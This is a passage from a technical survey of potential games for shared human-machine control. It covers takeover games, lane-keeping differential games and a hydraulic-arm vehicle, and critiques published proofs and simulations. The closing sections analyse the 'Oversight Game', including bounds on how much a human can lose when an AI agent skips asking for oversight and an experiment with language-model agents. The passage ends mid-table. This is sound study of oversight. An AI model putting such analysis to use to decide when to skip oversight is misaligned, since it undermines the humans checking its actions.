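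A simpler argument gives a much better bound. The private rewards add up to at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, so each player's value is within that distance of the shared total. Changing a policy can change this gap by at most twice that distance, so $\alpha\le2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20. Overman and Bayati derive this inequality in one of their proofs, and the estimate it needs is already the last line of Guo and colleagues' proof. The difference between the two bounds may partly explain why Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates of $\alpha$ grew much more slowly with $\gamma$ than their formula.

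They also bound $\alpha$ for games that are congestion games in every state, which is equivalent to having an exact potential in every state. Takeover games can have this property and still lack a potential for the whole task. But the bound is inversely proportional to the number of players, so it helps little when there are only two players.

Learning magnifies the error. Guo and colleagues consider players who each follow the gradient of their own value, and bound the average amount that these players could still gain by deviating. The bound includes a term proportional to the fourth root of $\alpha$ that does not shrink with more training, and halving it requires an $\alpha$ 16 times smaller. The players did far better than the bound in simulations, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be useful only when $\alpha$ is small.

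### α-potentials in continuous time

Later work mostly concerns continuous-time games with random disturbances. *BSDE Approach for α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games* (2025) motivates approximate potentials by noting that most dynamic games are not Markov potential games. *Distributed games with jumps* (2025) covers systems that can change abruptly. *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (2026) studies games as the number of players grows, which matters more for traffic than for one driver and one car.

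*An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Hao and Shi, 2026) is closer to shared control. It bounds $\alpha$ with a continuous-action version of the four-cell test, comparing mixed second derivatives that measure how much the machine's input changes the human's marginal cost and how much the human's input changes the machine's.

The lane game can show how such a bound behaves. Let the system's cost give twice the weight to distance from its line, and let each party shift the car by up to 5 units (50 cm) either way. The mixed derivatives are 2 for the driver and 4 for the system, so the bound on $\alpha$ is $|2-4|\times5\times5=50$. The corresponding potential is

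$$\Phi=2d^2-12d+3dm+3m^2,$$

which is lowest at $d=4.8$ and $m=-2.4$. There the driver could gain only 0.72 by steering differently, and the system only 1.92. The bound is so much larger because it covers every possible deviation from every pair of actions, including extreme ones. (Halving the system's costs would give an exact potential here, so an engineer wouldn't need the approximation.)

However, a small incentive to deviate doesn't mean the car is close to its equilibrium position. At the true equilibrium, $d=4.5$ and $m=-3$, so the car runs 15 cm from the centre line. At the potential optimum, it runs 24 cm from the line.

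Hao and Shi's equilibrium result applies to open-loop strategies, in which one party's inputs stay the same if the other deviates. Real drivers respond when the steering wheel pushes back, so the result describes them only approximately.

### A small incentive is not a small loss

Both $\delta$ and $\alpha$ compare a player's value before and after that player's own change. They don't limit how much one player's change affects the other, because terms in a player's value that depend only on the other player's action cancel out. If each takeover attempt cost the startled driver 50 instead of 5, the distance to the nearest potential game would stay the same, but the driver's cost at the handover would rise from 12 to 57.

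A theorem can limit the human's loss only if it restricts how far the two parties' values can differ. Overman and Bayati do this in two propositions about an agent that switches from asking to playing in one state while the human's policy stays fixed. Neither proposition needs the ask-burden assumption.

Proposition 1 assumes that the values of the human and the agent never differ by more than some amount $b$. Under this assumption, if the agent gains more than $2b$ by playing, the human gains too. The published proof also assumes a Markov potential game, but this is unnecessary. The human's gain equals the agent's gain plus the change in the difference between their values (human minus agent). That difference always lies between $-b$ and $b$, so it can fall by at most $2b$. The same argument shows that if the agent gains anything, the human loses less than $2b$.

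In Proposition 2, the game is a perturbed team game. If the agent doesn't lose by playing, then

$$V_H(\text{play})\ge V_H(\text{ask})-\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof first bounds the fall in the shared total. The agent's value doesn't fall, so the shared total falls by at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. The human's value can fall by up to $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ more than the shared total, so it falls by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. Proposition 1 gives essentially the same result. The two rewards differ by at most $2\kappa$ per step, so the values differ by at most $b=2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound on the human's loss is $2b$.

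With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the human can lose up to 40, which is equivalent to losing 0.4 at every step forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, this loss is 40% of the most the human could receive. If an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50, a loss of 40 corresponds to an 80% chance of an immediate violation. A bound this loose can't show that a particular switch is safe. To limit the loss to 1, $\kappa$ would have to be at most 0.0025.

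The bound could still limit the chance of a disaster whose penalty is far above 40. If the penalty were 5,000, a loss of 40 would correspond to a 0.8% chance of an immediate violation. But $\kappa$ has to cover the parties' disagreement about every action, including the disaster. If the agent's penalty were 4,990 and the human's 5,000, $\kappa$ would be at least 5 and the bound at least 2,000. For the bound to be useful, the parties would have to agree almost perfectly about the worst outcomes, which are probably the hardest to quantify.

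The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the switch moves the system permanently into a different region, where the shared reward is lower by $2\kappa$ per step, the agent's private reward rises from $-\kappa$ to $\kappa$, and the human's falls from $\kappa$ to $-\kappa$. The agent's total reward per step is therefore unchanged, while the human's falls by $4\kappa$.

The bound is much smaller when a switch has only brief effects. If the system behaves the same way after five steps whether or not the agent asked, only those five steps count, and the human can lose at most about 2. A designer may therefore learn more by checking how long a decision's effects last than by estimating $\kappa$ more precisely.

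### Rare surprises and wrong models

The errors considered so far are small but may affect every decision. A designer's model may instead be right for almost every driver and completely wrong for a few. Takashi Ui studied this case in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (2001), using Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris's definition of robustness.

Ui's theorem applies to a finite game with an exact potential and a single potential optimum. The players share the same prior beliefs about how likely each situation is, and each knows its own payoffs but may be unsure of the other's. With high probability, both players have the payoffs in the model. Any player who doesn't is committed, meaning that one action is best for it whatever the other player does. As the probability of a committed player approaches zero, there is always an equilibrium in which the players choose the potential optimum with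 probability approaching 1.

The original takeover game, with its handover thresholds of 1/4 for the human and 1/2 for the machine, illustrates why other equilibria can be fragile. Suppose a very small share of drivers always make a request. A machine that assigns enough probability to facing such a driver takes over, a driver who suspects that the machine does so makes a request, and so on. Because the two thresholds add up to less than 1, this chain can reach almost every situation under some patterns of belief, however rare the committed drivers are. Staying idle can't spread in the same way, because its thresholds, 3/4 and 1/2, add up to more than 1. Rare exceptions can therefore eliminate the idle equilibrium but not the handover equilibrium.

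For a single unsafe proposal in the shared-reward Oversight Game, the theorem favours the safe equilibrium because asking and overseeing is the only action pair that maximises the potential when the penalty is large. It doesn't guarantee that the parties will play this equilibrium. It also doesn't apply when two action pairs tie for the highest potential, or when the game is only close to a potential game.

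The theorem also does not protect against a model that is always wrong about the human. Suppose the designer assumes that the driver's cost-to-go under machine control is 6, as in the original takeover game, but this driver distrusts the system and the true figure is 12. The probability that the model is right is then zero. The handover is still optimal under the designer's potential, but it would cost the driver 13, compared with 10 for staying idle. The driver therefore never requests it, and a machine programmed for the handover incurs a cost of 2 on every failed attempt.

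The pairwise difference accounts for this mistake, but the resulting bound grows in proportion to the mistake's size. When the machine takes over, the designer's potential falls by 3 if the driver makes a request, while the driver's true cost rises by 3. The discrepancy is 6, so the bound guarantees only that the driver can't gain more than 6 by refusing the handover. The driver actually gains 3, which is within the bound but enough to make the recommendation wrong.

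## Continuous joint control: potential differential games

When a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the wheel, each adjusts its input continuously as the car moves. Engineers model this as a differential game, in which the players act on a system that follows a differential equation. In the linear-quadratic version,

$$\dot x=Fx+B_Hu_H+B_Au_A,$$

where $x$ lists the errors, such as the distance from the lane's centre and the heading error. $F$ describes how the errors evolve by themselves, and $B_H$ and $B_A$ describe how the two inputs change them. Party $i$ minimises

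$$J_i=\tfrac12\int_0^\infty\left(x^{\mathsf T}Q_ix+u_H^{\mathsf T}R_{iH}u_H+u_A^{\mathsf T}R_{iA}u_A\right)dt,$$

with $Q_i$ weighting the errors and the two $R$ matrices weighting the efforts. In this form both parties want every error to be zero, and they disagree only about the weights. A driver who wants to stay 60 cm left of the centre would need an extra term.

At an equilibrium in feedback strategies, each party's input is proportional to the errors, $u_i=-K_ix$, with the gain $K_i=R_{ii}^{-1}B_i^{\mathsf T}P_i$. The matrix $P_i$ gives party $i$'s cost-to-go, $\tfrac12x^{\mathsf T}P_ix$. To find it, engineers solve

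$$0=F_c^{\mathsf T}P_i+P_iF_c+Q_i+K_H^{\mathsf T}R_{iH}K_H+K_A^{\mathsf T}R_{iA}K_A,\qquad F_c=F-B_HK_H-B_AK_A,$$

once for each party. These are the coupled Riccati equations. A quadratic potential with weights $Q_p$ and $R_p$ would leave a single equation,

$$0=F^{\mathsf T}P_p+P_pF+Q_p-P_pBR_p^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}P_p,\qquad B=[B_H\;\,B_A],$$

which standard control software solves routinely.

### Why adding up the efforts fails

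Take a car with one error, its distance $x$ from the lane's centre in metres, and let $\dot x=u_H+u_A$. Each party's cost function gives a weight of 3 to $x^2$ and 1 to the square of its own effort. The coupled equations reduce to

$$p_H^2+2p_Hp_A=3,\qquad p_A^2+2p_Hp_A=3,$$

so both gains are 1. Each party steers back at 1 m/s per metre of error.

For a single decision, $3x^2+u_H^2+u_A^2$ would be an exact potential, because the other party's effort would be a private term. In the continuous game, minimising this function gives gains of about 1.22, which are not the equilibrium gains. The other party's effort is no longer private, because it responds to the error. When the driver corrects less, the system corrects more, so a driver who doesn't count the system's effort has a reason to correct less. Private terms caused the same problem in the takeover recursion. The sum would be a correct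 potential if both parties counted both efforts, or if they fixed their inputs in advance.

A different function, $2x^2+u_H^2+u_A^2$, does give gains of 1. It also matches the driver's incentives, but only while the system keeps its gain of 1, because the system's squared effort then equals $x^2$ and adds the weight on $x^2$ that the function otherwise lacks. The function is therefore a potential only for deviations from this equilibrium, which is a weaker property than the definition for a single decision requires.

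### The exact condition

The usual test for a potential differential game uses the Hamiltonian, which adds the current cost to the effect of the current motion on later costs:

$$H_i=\tfrac12\left(x^{\mathsf T}Q_ix+u_H^{\mathsf T}R_{iH}u_H+u_A^{\mathsf T}R_{iA}u_A\right)+\lambda_i^{\mathsf T}\dot x.$$

The costate $\lambda_i$ measures how much a slightly larger error adds to party $i$'s future cost, and equals $P_ix$ at the equilibrium. The derivative $\partial H_i/\partial u_i=R_{ii}u_i+B_i^{\mathsf T}\lambda_i$ is thus the cost of pushing slightly harder now, including the later consequences. Varga and colleagues call the game an exact potential differential game if

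$$\frac{\partial H_p}{\partial u_i}=\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial u_i}$$

for both parties, where $H_p$ is the potential's Hamiltonian.

This condition is demanding because one matrix $P_p$ has to reproduce both parties' marginal future costs. Varga's dissertation, *Limited Information Shared Control and its Applications to Large Vehicle Manipulators* (2023), lists three structures under which a potential can exist, taken from work by Fonseca-Morales and Hernández-Lerma. In the first, all players' running costs depend on the errors in the same way. The second requires, among other things, that each player's input affects only its own part of the system, and the third requires that each player's cost depends only on its own error. A driver and a lane-keeping system move the same car and their costs depend on the same position, so they can only use the first structure, which doesn't let them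 weigh errors differently.

The dissertation treats these structures as necessary, but the theorem it quotes shows only that they are sufficient. Attempts to relax the condition show that some games without these structures come very close to having an exact potential.

### Matching only the signs

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology proposed the first relaxation. Varga, Inga and colleagues (2021), in *Ordinal Potential Differential Games to Model Human-Machine Interaction in Vehicle-Manipulators*, require only that the two derivatives have the same sign. At the equilibrium both are zero, so the test would read $0=0$. They therefore multiply every optimal input by $1+\varepsilon$, with a small positive $\varepsilon$. For parties with one input each, the condition becomes

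$$\left(B_i^{\mathsf T}P_px\right)\left(B_i^{\mathsf T}P_ix\right)\ge0$$

for both parties and every $x$.

Both factors are linear in $x$, so if the row vectors $B_i^{\mathsf T}P_p$ and $B_i^{\mathsf T}P_i$ pointed in different directions, some $x$ would make one factor positive and the other negative. Unless one vector is zero, they must therefore be positive multiples of each other, so that $B_i^{\mathsf T}P_p=\omega_iB_i^{\mathsf T}P_i$. Multiplying party $i$'s costs by $\omega_i$ then makes the derivatives equal. An ordinal potential that works in every state is therefore a weighted potential, like the one obtained for the lane game by halving the system's costs.

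The published examples support this. Doubling the automation's cost function in the first example from 2021 gives a potential whose weights, after rescaling, match the identified ones to within rounding. Multiplying the first player's cost function by about 1.08 makes the dissertation's two-state example an exact potential game in this sense, although Varga says it cannot be one.

Two obstacles remain even when rescaling is allowed. Since $P_p$ is symmetric, the weights must satisfy

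$$\omega_H\,B_H^{\mathsf T}P_HB_A=\omega_A\,B_A^{\mathsf T}P_AB_H.$$

This is a continuous counterpart of the four-cell test. The left side measures how much the machine's push changes the human's marginal future cost, and the right side measures the reverse. If they have opposite signs, no positive weights can make them equal. The resulting $Q_p$ must also not assign a negative cost to any error, which becomes harder to satisfy with more states.

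To find an ordinal potential, the 2021 method adjusts $Q_p$ and $R_p$ until the optimal inputs match those of the original game along one simulated run. *Identification Methods for Ordinal Potential Differential Games* (Varga, Huang and Hohmann, 2023) adds two methods. The faster one needs no trajectory and looks directly for parallel vectors. The paper calls this requirement stricter than matching signs, which is true only if the signs are checked along particular trajectories instead of in every state.

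Their second method is for cases where the first finds no solution. It checks the signs only near the moments when a derivative crosses zero, and requires the Riccati equation to hold only approximately. It measures the remaining error by summing its diagonal entries, so positive and negative errors can cancel.

Varga and colleagues also state that the faster method requires (n + 1)/2 to exceed the total number of inputs, where n is the number of states. This condition can't be necessary. The dissertation's example has two states and two inputs, so it fails the condition (1.5 is less than 2), yet the potential obtained by rescaling satisfies all the method's equations. The 2023 paper's example, with six states and four inputs, also fails the condition, although Varga and colleagues report a solution. The proof assumes that if the parallel-vector equations have only one solution, that solution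 must violate the other constraints, but it may well satisfy them.

### Measuring the distance and finding the potential

Near-potential differential games, the second relaxation, allow the derivatives to differ by a limited amount. Varga and colleagues extend the static idea of a nearby potential game and define the distance for party $i$ as

$$\sigma_i(t)=\left\|\frac{\partial H_p}{\partial u_i}-\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial u_i}\right\|.$$

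A game is near-potential if this stays below a small constant $\Delta$ for both parties.

Again both derivatives vanish at the optimum, so the authors perturb the inputs by $\varepsilon$, which multiplies the whole distance. Any game can then be made to look close to a potential game by choosing a small enough $\varepsilon$. A more useful number is

$$D=\max_i\left\|B_i^{\mathsf T}P_p-B_i^{\mathsf T}P_i\right\|,$$

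which doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The 2022 paper limits this number times the largest size of the state.

The procedure for finding the potential works backwards from behaviour to costs:

1. Estimate the two gains from measured or simulated inputs, and stack them in one matrix $K$.
2. Look for $Q_p$, $R_p$ and $P_p$ that make $K$ optimal for a single controller:
$$F^{\mathsf T}P_p+P_pF+Q_p-P_pBK=0,\qquad B^{\mathsf T}P_p=R_pK.$$
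3. Require every eigenvalue of $Q_p$ and $R_p$ to lie between 1 and $\beta$, and make $\beta$ as small as possible. This excludes the useless solution in which all weights are zero and fixes the scale.
4. Require the distance to stay below $\Delta$. If no solution exists, increase $\Delta$ and try again.

Most of these conditions are linear matrix inequalities, and solvers can quickly find the best solution under such conditions. The dissertation's version reduces the distance limit automatically instead of leaving it fixed. Both versions also set nonconvex lower limits on certain matrix norms, so the usual guarantee of finding the best solution doesn't cover the full problem as printed.

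If step 2 succeeds, the potential's optimal control law is exactly $K$. When $K$ is the true equilibrium gain, the potential therefore produces the same trajectories as the original game, whatever the distance $D$. The papers don't point out this consequence. The distance then measures only how well the potential matches each party's incentives. Any difference in the trajectories must come from errors in estimating $K$, such as those caused by measurement noise, or from the solver's tolerance.

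The procedure also takes both cost functions and both matrices $P_i$ as inputs, so the engineer has to solve the coupled equations first and saves no work in finding the equilibrium. Varga acknowledges that for linear-quadratic games the challenge is finding a compact substitute for the game rather than finding the equilibrium.

### Testing the trajectory bound

A bound on the difference between trajectories would still be useful for a potential that someone chose by another method, such as adding up the efforts. Let $x_p$ be the trajectory under the potential and $x^*$ the one at the equilibrium, both starting from $x_0$. For two players, the dissertation's bound is

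$$\|x_p(t)-x^*(t)\|\le2\|B\|\,D\,t\,e^{ct}\,\|x_0\|,$$

where $c$ is the larger norm of the two closed-loop system matrices. The bound is linear in the distance $D$, but it grows exponentially with time.

In the example of the car with one error, the car starts 1 m from the centre. The error shrinks at a rate of 2 per second at the equilibrium and about 2.45 per second under the summed objective. The distance $D$ is about 0.22.

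| Time | Actual difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.4 cm | 1.1 m |
| 1 s | 4.9 cm | 7.4 m |
| 2 s | 1.1 cm | 171 m |
| 5 s | 0.04 mm | about 660 km |

Both trajectories stay between 0 and 1 m, so they are never more than 1 m apart. The bound already exceeds 1 m after half a second.

The exponential growth comes from using matrix norms, which are positive even when the system is stable. A bound based on how fast the errors decay is much tighter. In this example, the standard formula for the effect of a change in gain gives $0.45\,t\,e^{-2t}$, which never exceeds 8.3 cm. The earlier bound in the 2022 paper is at most 11 cm here, but its proof rearranges matrix exponentials in a way that is valid only if the matrices commute, which they always do when there is one error but rarely do when there are several.

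In a later letter, Varga puts the perturbation $\varepsilon$ in the denominator of the coefficient, which makes the coefficient 100 times larger at $\varepsilon=0.01$. If the engineer measures the distance with the same $\varepsilon$, it is 100 times smaller and the two effects cancel. But a value of $\Delta$ reported without its $\varepsilon$ gives no bound. The derivation also drops one term because it has $\varepsilon$ as a factor, but keeps another term with the same factor.

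The letter calls the coefficient "time-invariant", although the formula contains $t$. To extend the result to unlimited time, Varga assumes that the distance does not increase from one interval to the next. This assumption is too weak, because the distance would have to shrink faster than the exponential grows.

### Helping with an error the machine cannot measure

The Karlsruhe group developed these games for a road-maintenance vehicle with a large hydraulic arm. The operator moves the arm with a joystick while the automation steers the vehicle. Moving the vehicle also moves the arm, so the automation could help the operator, but it has no sensor for the arm's error and no information about where the operator wants the arm to go. Limited-information shared control is meant to let the automation help without these inputs.

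The design starts in a simulator or test area, where sensors can measure everything. Engineers write down an overall objective for the joint system, then search for a cost function for the automation such that its equilibrium with the human serves that objective. This full-information design uses no potential. For the vehicle and arm, it produced the following error weights:

| Error | Human (assumed) | Overall objective | Automation (computed) |
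|---|---|---|---|
| arm, sideways | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.21 |
| arm, angle | 1 | 0.5 | 3.37 |
| vehicle, sideways | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| vehicle, heading | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The automation's weight on the arm's angle is far higher than the human's or the overall objective's. The search selects automation weights that produce good joint behaviour, so they needn't resemble the human's weights or those in the overall objective.

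In the second step, the engineers identify a potential for this game. They use it in the third step to estimate the missing errors from the inputs. The idea is simple: if an operator always applies $u_H=-2x$, a joystick input of −0.4 reveals an error of 0.2. The general estimate, called the cooperation state, is a weighted sum of both inputs,

$$x_\kappa=\Xi_Au_A+\Xi_Hu_H.$$

Varga derives the weights from the potential's optimality conditions, which give

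$$x=-\left(P_pF+Q_p+F^{\mathsf T}P_p\right)^\dagger P_pBu.$$

The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives a best approximation when an ordinary inverse doesn't exist. The rows for the arm's errors contain $\Xi_A$ and $\Xi_H$. The 2022 paper has a minus sign before $F^{\mathsf T}P_p$, which changes the result. For example, for a single unstable error, $\dot x=x+u_H+u_A$, with a potential that weights the error by 4 and each effort by 1, the formula with the minus sign returns twice the actual error.

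With the correct sign, the potential turns out to be unnecessary. The equations in step 2 of the identification make the bracket equal to $K^{\mathsf T}R_pK$ and $P_pB$ equal to $K^{\mathsf T}R_p$. If the inputs don't outnumber the errors and the rows of $K$ are independent, the formula simplifies to

$$x=-K^\dagger u.$$

The simplified formula no longer contains $Q_p$ or $R_p$, so the designer can calculate the cooperation state directly from the gains of the full-information design and skip the second step. The formula also shows that the estimate misses at least one combination of errors. The vehicle and arm have four errors and three inputs, so at least one combination does not affect the inputs, and the pseudo-inverse sets it to zero.

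The last step is to design the controller for normal use. It sets how fast the steering changes based on the vehicle's errors, its own current steering input and the cooperation state. Engineers choose its cost weights so that, in simulation, its steering stays as close as possible to that of the full-information controller.

The dissertation gives two stability tests for the result, and no design can pass the first. That test requires all eigenvalues of a matrix to have negative real parts, but one block of the matrix's rows is a multiple of another, so it always has a zero eigenvalue. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to a constant joystick input, which the automation can't remove. The second test avoids this problem by adding a model of the operator, but its outcome depends on the operator behaving as modelled.

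Much of the design depends on the operator in the same way, because the engineer needs the human's cost function and the system's dynamics before any of the four steps. Varga chose the human weights in the table by trial, and the sixteen-person study used one operator model for everyone. If an operator reacts half as strongly as modelled, the automation will underestimate the arm's error. It will also treat a deliberate movement to a new position as a correction. The dissertation offers a personalised version that fits the final gains to recordings of one operator working with the full-information controller. Varga reports that it is less robust than the version tuned in simulation.

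### Keeping both objectives

A human's behaviour can also change during the task, so the adaptive method in Varga's *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* keeps re-estimating the human's cost function. A recursive least-squares filter estimates both parties' gains, giving recent measurements more influence than old ones. The method then finds the cost-function weights that come closest to satisfying the coupled Riccati equations with those gains, and uses these weights to repeat the full-information design.

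In the paper's simulated example, the human's weight on the arm's error suddenly falls from 50 to 0.5, and their gain on that error drops from 3.16 to 0.72. A fixed controller would still be designed for the stronger corrections, whereas the adaptive one can recalculate its share of the work. The adaptive controller solves the coupled equations at every redesign, so it needs no agreement between the parties beyond the existence of an equilibrium.

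This flexibility has drawbacks. The filter must discount old data quickly enough to track changes in the human's behavior but slowly enough for its estimates to settle. Several sets of weights can explain the same gains, and Varga notes that in practice the result may depend on where the search starts. The proposed stability check calculates the eigenvalues of the closed-loop system at each time step, but negative real parts at every step don't guarantee stability when the gains keep changing. The human may also react to each redesign, and the paper includes no proof that this mutual adjustment converges.

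The designs by Na and Cole and by Zhao and Zhu also need no potential, but like this one they depend on a model of the driver's objective.

For the road-maintenance vehicle, the choice between the two Karlsruhe methods depends on the sensors. The adaptive controller needs measurements of every error, including the arm's, so it can't replace limited-information control on a machine without an arm sensor. With that sensor, the engineer can solve the two-objective game directly and has little reason to look for a potential.

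## Computer simulations and language-model experiments

Most published simulations of these models give the human and the machine the same objective. They show that a computer can calculate or learn an equilibrium, but they leave out the disagreement that a potential function is supposed to handle. The objectives do differ in the vehicle-and-arm simulation by Varga and colleagues, in one of the gridworld runs by Overman and Bayati, and in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which covers planning for automated cars that share the road with human drivers.

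| Experiment | Stand-in for the human | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Flip Co-op: single error, vehicle path | fixed control rule | identical |
| August 2026 takeover tests | fixed control rule | identical |
| Vehicle with arm | assumed cost function | different weights on the same errors |
| Oversight gridworld, main run | second learning program | identical |
| Oversight gridworld, unequal costs | second learning program | same penalty for harm, separate effort costs |
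| Tool use | language model | identical |
| Mixed traffic | driver with estimated preferences | separate |

### Takeovers with one shared cost

In the first Flip Co-op example, Banik and Hovakimyan track a single error $x$ over 30 steps. The human reduces the error by 9% per step and the machine by 6%, but the running cost is $1.2x^2$ under human control and $1.0x^2$ under machine control. Acting costs $0.35x^2$ for the human and $0.2x^2$ for the machine. Both parties minimise the total cost. Banik and Hovakimyan vary only $p$, the probability that a human override succeeds without the machine's help.

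Banik and Hovakimyan report that control shifts differently at each value of $p$. At $p=0.4$, a human in control hands over to the machine. At $p=0.55$, the human takes control early, and the parties return it to the machine near the end. At $p=0.7$, the human takes control from the machine at the start.

The patterns for $p=0.4$ and $p=0.55$ can't both be optimal. A lone override is never best when $p$ is below $0.35/(0.35+0.2)\approx0.64$, and the other options don't depend on $p$, so the best plan must be the same for both values. In fact, neither pattern is optimal. Handing control to the machine is worthwhile only if it saves at least $0.55x^2$. If the final costs equal the running costs, the recursion gives a saving of at most $0.15x^2$ at any step, so a human in control should always keep it. If the machine has control, the human should take it during the first 20 steps and leave it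 with the machine during the last ten. This holds for all three values of $p$, since $p$ affects only whether the machine should help with the transfer.

Banik and Hovakimyan repeat the example with 40 steps in *Flip-Team* and still describe the plan at 0.55 as alternating. The same paper has a finer, more reliable test that varies $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and counts the steps at which a lone override is optimal. There are none until $p$ reaches about 0.68, and 32 of 40 at 0.9, close to what the recursion gives.

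The second Flip Co-op example follows a vehicle along a straight, through a left-hand bend and onto another straight. The costs peak in the bend, and $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.8 on the way in and falls again afterwards. Banik and Hovakimyan show that, depending on the inputs, the recursion can have the machine drive for much of the route, including the bend, or have the human drive for most of it. The example doesn't compare the recursion with a simpler rule, so it doesn't show how much the switching helps.

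Neither example uses the potential game, which Banik and Hovakimyan derive but don't simulate. A simulation would probably have revealed that the game's printed recursion is missing system matrices. It would also have shown how easily the condition for an exact potential fails. In the single-error example, suppose $p=1$ and the human's running cost under human control is $1.1x^2$ instead of $1.2x^2$, while the machine's costs stay the same. The two parties then disagree about the future cost of human control by $0.08x^2$ at the last step and by $0.33x^2$ five steps earlier.

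### The August 2026 takeover tests

The lane-keeping test in *Flip-Team* lasts 30 steps of 0.1 seconds at 15 m/s. Banik and Hovakimyan score each policy by its worst-case cost over all starting errors of a given size. The cost is 270.2 if the machine always drives, 222.5 if the human always drives and 219.8 if the machine starts and the parties switch optimally. Switching lowers the cost by 18.65% compared with the machine driving alone, but by only about 1% compared with the human driving alone.

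The probabilistic override does not affect this result, because with the costs in this test a lone override is worthwhile only if $p$ is at least 2/3, and Banik and Hovakimyan set it to 0.6. The simulated drivers also steer poorly. With the printed gains, both make the car weave across the lane, and about two-thirds of the initial swing remains after three seconds.

In *Principled Authority Switching*, Banik and Hovakimyan simulate a small drone that must descend to a target height, running 1,000 trials with random starting states. The human's override probability is 0.3 at first, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 near the end.

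| Policy | Total cost | Average switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimal switching | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 0% in the machine's hands, 100% in the human's |
| machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The cost of optimal switching is 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, but the table contradicts those figures. The rule based on the size of the error does worst, but it is a weak baseline because it ignores the cost of switching.

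Both tests use the same cost function to determine the policy and to score it, so a correctly calculated optimum can't score worse than the other policies. The experiments therefore measure how large the gain is under the assumed costs, and the gain over the best fixed driver is small.

### Different cost functions for a vehicle and its arm

Varga and colleagues simulate the road-maintenance vehicle with an assumed operator. The operator and the automation weight the same four errors differently but have the same targets for the vehicle and arm.

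The procedure finds a potential that weights errors in each part of the machine roughly as the party controlling that part does, rather than averaging the two cost functions. Its weights on the arm's sideways and angular errors are 3.97 and 1.17, close to the operator's 4.5 and 1. Its weights on the vehicle's sideways and heading errors are 1.12 and 0.38, close to the automation's 1.32 and 0.35.

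Varga and colleagues test the procedure's robustness by adding random noise to the simulated measurements before identifying the potential. They then compare the trajectories under the potential with those of the original game.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Largest mismatch in incentives | Largest trajectory difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 0.0010 | 0.0123 |
| 20 dB | 0.0326 | 0.0198 |
| 10 dB | 0.1164 | 0.0642 |
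| 5 dB | 0.1365 | 0.0761 |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the signal has 1,000 times the power of the noise. At 5 dB, it has about three times the power. From 30 dB to 5 dB, the noise's amplitude grows about 18-fold, but the trajectory difference grows only about sixfold. This difference combines distances and angles, but if all of it were sideways error in metres, the worst case would be 7.6 cm.

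This is good evidence that the procedure tolerates noisy sensors, but not that it tolerates a wrong model of the operator. The noise affects only the estimated control gains, and the procedure still receives both true cost functions.

### Learning to ask in a gridworld

The theorems about the Oversight Game assume an equilibrium or a particular change of policy. In their experiments, Overman and Bayati test whether two learners can find a safe policy by themselves.

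In the first experiment, an agent has learned a route across a 10-by-12 grid. Overman and Bayati then put lava in three places along the route without retraining the agent. A control layer learns when to ask, while a simulated human learns when to oversee. The simulated human recognises lava but doesn't know the way to the goal, so each correction is a random action that avoids the lava.

Both learners receive the same reward, which subtracts 50 for entering lava, 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and 0.05 for every step. The lava penalty is well above the roughly 20 that the 2025 safety theorem requires given the penalties for asking and overseeing. Each learner adjusts only its own action probabilities, favoring actions that have recently earned more reward.

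Violations fall from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both parties at first intervene at about half of the steps, then settle at 28.2%. The agent reaches the goal, although neither learner's reward depends directly on reaching it.

The learned policy also asks before danger is immediate. At the third step, the proposed move is still safe but leads towards lava further on, and a sideways correction opens another route. The gap in the 2025 proof about losses to the original task concerned such corrections, which learners do make in the gridworld.

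### A gridworld with unequal costs

The most direct test of partial alignment is in an appendix. The agent and the human still share the penalties for lava and for each step, but now only the agent is penalized for asking (0.05 per question), and only the human is penalized for overseeing (0.5 each time). The learners again reach zero violations, with the agent asking at about 40% of steps and the human overseeing at about 32%.

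Overman and Bayati attribute the gap to the penalty for asking, which is ten times smaller, so the agent asks more freely. But a question that the human doesn't respond to has no effect, and the two rates imply that this happens at 8% of steps or more. If both policies were deterministic, the agent could gain by dropping those questions, so the policies would not be an exact equilibrium. The gain would be only 0.05 per question, which may be too small to affect learning.

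Overman and Bayati use the run to illustrate their proposition on approximate alignment, which limits how much the human can lose when the agent stops asking. With private costs of up to 0.5 and $\gamma=0.99$, that limit is 200, equal to four lava penalties, so the proposition doesn't explain the absence of violations. They measured violations and intervention rates, not the change in the human's value that the proposition concerns.

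A more likely explanation is that the parties still agree about everything important, since they share a penalty for lava that is 100 times the larger of their two private costs. They disagree only about who bears the burden of the precautions. A harder test would reward the agent for an action the human considers unsafe.

### Language models as agent and overseer

Overman and Bayati call their second experiment their primary validation. It uses 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles tasks with tools such as email, payments or a smart lock. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to let party guests into the house from 8 PM but doesn't say when their access should end.

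Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a small game with about ten states, usually including two or three risky decisions, and estimated how likely and how serious the harm would be. At every step, one language model answers "play" or "ask" and another answers "trust" or "oversee". Both are copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each with its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. The two models share a reward. Completing the task adds 30, asking and overseeing each subtract 3, and a violation subtracts between 18 and 50.

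Overman and Bayati trained the pair on 114 scenarios and tested it on the other 30. Across ten runs, the results were:

| | Agent asks | Human stand-in oversees |
|---|---|---|
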